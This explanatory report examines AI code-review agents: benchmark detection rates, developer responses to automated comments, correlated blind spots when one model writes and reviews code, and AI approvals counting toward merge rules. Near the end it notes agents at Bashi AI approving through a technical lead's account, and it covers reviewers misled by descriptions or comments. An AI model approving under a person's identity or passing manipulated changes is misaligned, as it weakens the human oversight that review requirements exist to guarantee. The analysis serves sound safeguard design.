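Measuring how often a reviewer detects defects requires code with known defects. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects, each a pull request containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Reviewers had caught the bug before the merge in half of the tasks, and it was found only after the merge in the other half. The review agents weren't told about the bugs, and a panel of three language models decided whether any of their findings matched the known bug.

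| Model used by the review agent | Bug matched by the top finding | Bug matched by one of the top five | Average findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 72% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 58% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 57% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36% | 48% | 2.3 |

Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and Opus 5 in July, so progress was fast, and newer models probably do better. But part of the gain comes from reporting more findings. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, the number of findings nearly tripled, while the share of bugs matched by the top finding rose by only about 6 points. The benchmark doesn't measure how many of the extra findings were false alarms, because it checks them against only one known bug per pull request.

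Agents, too, detected fewer bugs in larger changes. Each increase of one standard deviation in the log of the number of changed lines cut the odds of detection by 41%, which would lower a detection rate of 72% to about 60%. Agents also did much better when the bug was visible in the diff. That was true of 46.1% of the bugs in the open-source projects but only 22.8% of those in two very large repositories at one company, where Yang and colleagues found that performance dropped by up to 25.5%. The agents are therefore weakest on long, context-dependent change sets, where reviewers most need help.

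*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower detection rates. It traced 584 known defects back to the pull requests that introduced them. The strongest of the eight agents tested detected about a third, and Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, detected 8.1%. The two benchmarks use different bugs and agents, so the gap doesn't show that either is wrong, but a team can't assume that any published detection rate applies to its own code.

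### What developers do with the comments

Field data are closer to everyday use but provide less information about defects. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied comments by CodeRabbit, a widely used automated reviewer, in 239 public projects up to September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% and rejected 56.3%. Of the comments about how the program functions, they rejected 35.8% as invalid, for example because the problem wasn't real or the comment was out of scope.

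These percentages cover only the 31,073 of 332,693 comments that got a reply. Developers may be more likely to reply when they disagree, and may silently fix the problem when they agree. As a share of all comments, explicit rejections are about 5% rather than 56.3%, and explicit acceptances are about 3%. The choice of denominator could explain much of the difference between CodeRabbit's record and Anthropic's figure of under 1%.

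The effects on the review process are also mixed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* cites a company study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments, yet pull requests took longer to close on average. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, which covers 1.02 million pull requests in 207 GitHub projects, found that decisions often came faster when AI agents took part in reviews, but review quality was no better. Both results are associations, and projects may use agents for different kinds of changes.

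### When writer and reviewer miss the same defects

Claude both writes and reviews about 90% of the Claude Code team's code, according to *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026). OpenAI also uses the same underlying model as writer and reviewer. It therefore matters whether the writer and reviewer fail independently.

Suppose the writing agent misses 20% of a class of defects, such as mistakes with time zones, and leaves them in the change set. The reviewer, tested separately, also misses 20% of such defects. If their failures are independent, the reviewer misses a fifth of what the writer left, and 4% get through. If they share all their blind spots, the reviewer misses exactly the defects that the writer left, and all 20% get through. Between these extremes, the share that gets through is

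0.04 + 0.16·*ρ*,

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two agents' failures.

| Correlation between failures | Defects that get past both | Share of the writer's remaining defects that the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

A reviewer that catches 80% of defects in a benchmark could catch a much smaller share in code written by the same model it runs on. Starting the reviewer in a fresh session keeps it from seeing the writing agent's reasoning but doesn't change the model. Both agents may also read the same misleading text. Yang and colleagues found cases in which review agents trusted inaccurate descriptions or code comments.

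In OpenAI's field data, authors changed the code after 46% of the automated reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues conclude from the field data that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. In a separate test, the reviewer also found more of the known issues in human-written code than in Codex's. Blind spots shared by Codex and the reviewer could explain these differences, but Codex may also leave different or subtler bugs. The test probably understates the problem because its known issues came from an earlier model's comments that people had confirmed, so it leaves out bugs that no model in the series notices.

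Studies outside code review have measured how often different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that this is more common among more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

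This weakens the case for voting, but a second model can still help. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and a code review needs only one reviewer to find a defect. A team can collect every model's findings and verify each one, whereas a majority vote would discard a defect that only one model found. In *Copilot code review* (2026), GitHub announced that reviews at the "Balanced" level, which it had made the default a month earlier, now use three reviewer models and another model that combines their findings.

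Small tests by paddo, the developer who had other models recheck Claude's reviews, suggest why this could help. On one coding task, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while a Gemini model passed them every time. But about a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong, so using more models also means more findings to verify. More agents aren't always the best use of money. In tests by Yang and colleagues, using several agents improved detection by 4.7% at over five times the cost, while a prompt that encouraged one agent to explore more improved it by 5.8% at 1.1 times the cost.

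The best agent in that benchmark missed 20% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 36% of the bugs the reviewers had missed. So bugs that are hard for people are somewhat harder for the agent too, but it still found most of them.

### Does the list help the person see more?

Yang and colleagues calculate that human reviewers and the best agent would together catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone. The researchers fixed the 50% by drawing half of the tasks from bugs that reviewers had caught and half from bugs they had missed, so it isn't a measured detection rate. They left out bugs that nobody ever found. The 82.1% assumes that reviewers who see the agent's list would still catch every bug they caught without it.

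*Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini et al., 2020), the experiment on existing comments mentioned earlier, gives some support for that assumption. In the experiment, a visible comment about one bug didn't make reviewers overlook other types. When the comment was about a type that reviewers don't normally look for, they became more likely to find another bug of that type.

A machine's review may have a different effect, because a ranked list of eight findings looks more complete than a single comment. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers worked with reviews by a language model. The reviews redirected the developers' attention but didn't save them time or make them more confident. The developers found more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. The list may have drawn them away from serious defects elsewhere, or the model may have found few serious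 defects to add. Models have improved since, which could make the lists more useful and also make people more likely to stop looking when they reach the end.

Trębacz reports early signs of such reliance at OpenAI, where people have started to treat the automated review as verification and may assume that code with a clean review is safe to release. OpenAI monitors how many issues still get through and doesn't consider the problem large so far. It has also seen fewer merged pull requests that later needed bug fixes, though better drafts could also explain the drop.

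### Validating findings and reviewing the change set

A person who validates findings checks whether each one is right, while a person who reviews the change set also looks for problems the findings don't cover. The engineers at Bashi AI described something close to validation, and Manji notes that people who work this way may share the agent's blind spots.

Suppose the automated reviewer finds 70 of 100 defects, and a person reading without help finds half of any group of defects.

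- If the person also reads the rest of the code just as well as before, they find 15 of the remaining 30, and the total is 85.
- If the list holds most of their attention and they find only 10% of the remaining defects, the total is 73.
- If they only validate the list and mistakenly dismiss 5% of the real findings, the total is between 66 and 67, slightly worse than the machine alone.

Validating an automated reviewer's findings can still be worthwhile, because it spares the author from fixing problems that don't exist. But it checks only those findings, while an approval seems to cover the whole change, and it can use up all the available time. A reviewer who has 20 minutes for a pull request with 7.5 findings can spend 2 minutes 40 seconds on each, which leaves no time for the other lines.

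Reading the code before the automated reviewer's findings should help, for the same reason as noting what a change ought to affect before reading its summary. The reviewer can then concentrate on what the tool is likely to have missed. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, people did relatively better than agents on maintainability and relatively worse on severe bugs. The reviewer can also look at files the tool skipped, which Copilot's reviews list. To find out whether its human reviewers do more than validate the tool's findings, a team could plant defects that the tool is known to miss and count how many the reviewers find.

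### When the second approval comes from a machine

In January 2022, GitHub (2022) added a setting that stops its automation service from approving pull requests, because a developer could use the service to meet a repository's approval requirement and merge a change that no other user had reviewed. More than four years later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced AI approvals that count towards the same requirement. They are off by default, and administrators can restrict them to certain files. New commits cancel these approvals, just as they cancel a person's.

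Even where these approvals are off, each Copilot review includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. That assessment doesn't count towards the requirement, but a hurried reviewer can copy it. According to GitHub (2026), Copilot can now also review very large pull requests, and it can automatically review pull requests written by GitHub's own coding agent.

Anthropic still left approval to people in March but has since moved in the same direction. Its *Claude Approvals* documentation describes a feature, now in public beta, that lets a team set how many people must approve changes to each part of the code and where Claude may approve them. The documentation warns that a change can then merge when only its author has looked at it, because Claude's approval can satisfy a GitHub requirement for one approval and the author can count as the one person required by the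 team's policy. Allowing Claude to approve changes also doesn't start a code review, so Claude can approve an unreviewed change unless the team requires a passed review first.

With such an approval, the rule still guarantees a second check but no longer a second person. This could improve the filtering of defects. A person who approves 98% of change sets, whether sound or defective, adds no information, while an automated reviewer that rejects most defective ones and approves most sound ones adds a good deal. But requiring a second person also keeps any one developer from merging a harmful change alone. An automated reviewer is a weaker safeguard against that, because the developer writes the description, which may mislead it, and can revise the change until it passes. The team also loses a second person who knows about the change and has accepted some responsibility for it.

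AI approvals leave a clearer record than those at Bashi AI, where agents approved through the technical lead's account. GitHub labels Copilot's reviews as Copilot's, so an auditor can separate them from people's. But a team that wants to guarantee approval by a second person still has to count only approvals from listed people, as Manji proposed, and protect that rule from being changed. Anyone who can merge a policy file into the main branch can turn on Claude Approvals, unless an organization owner has turned the feature off. In some repositories, agents can merge too.
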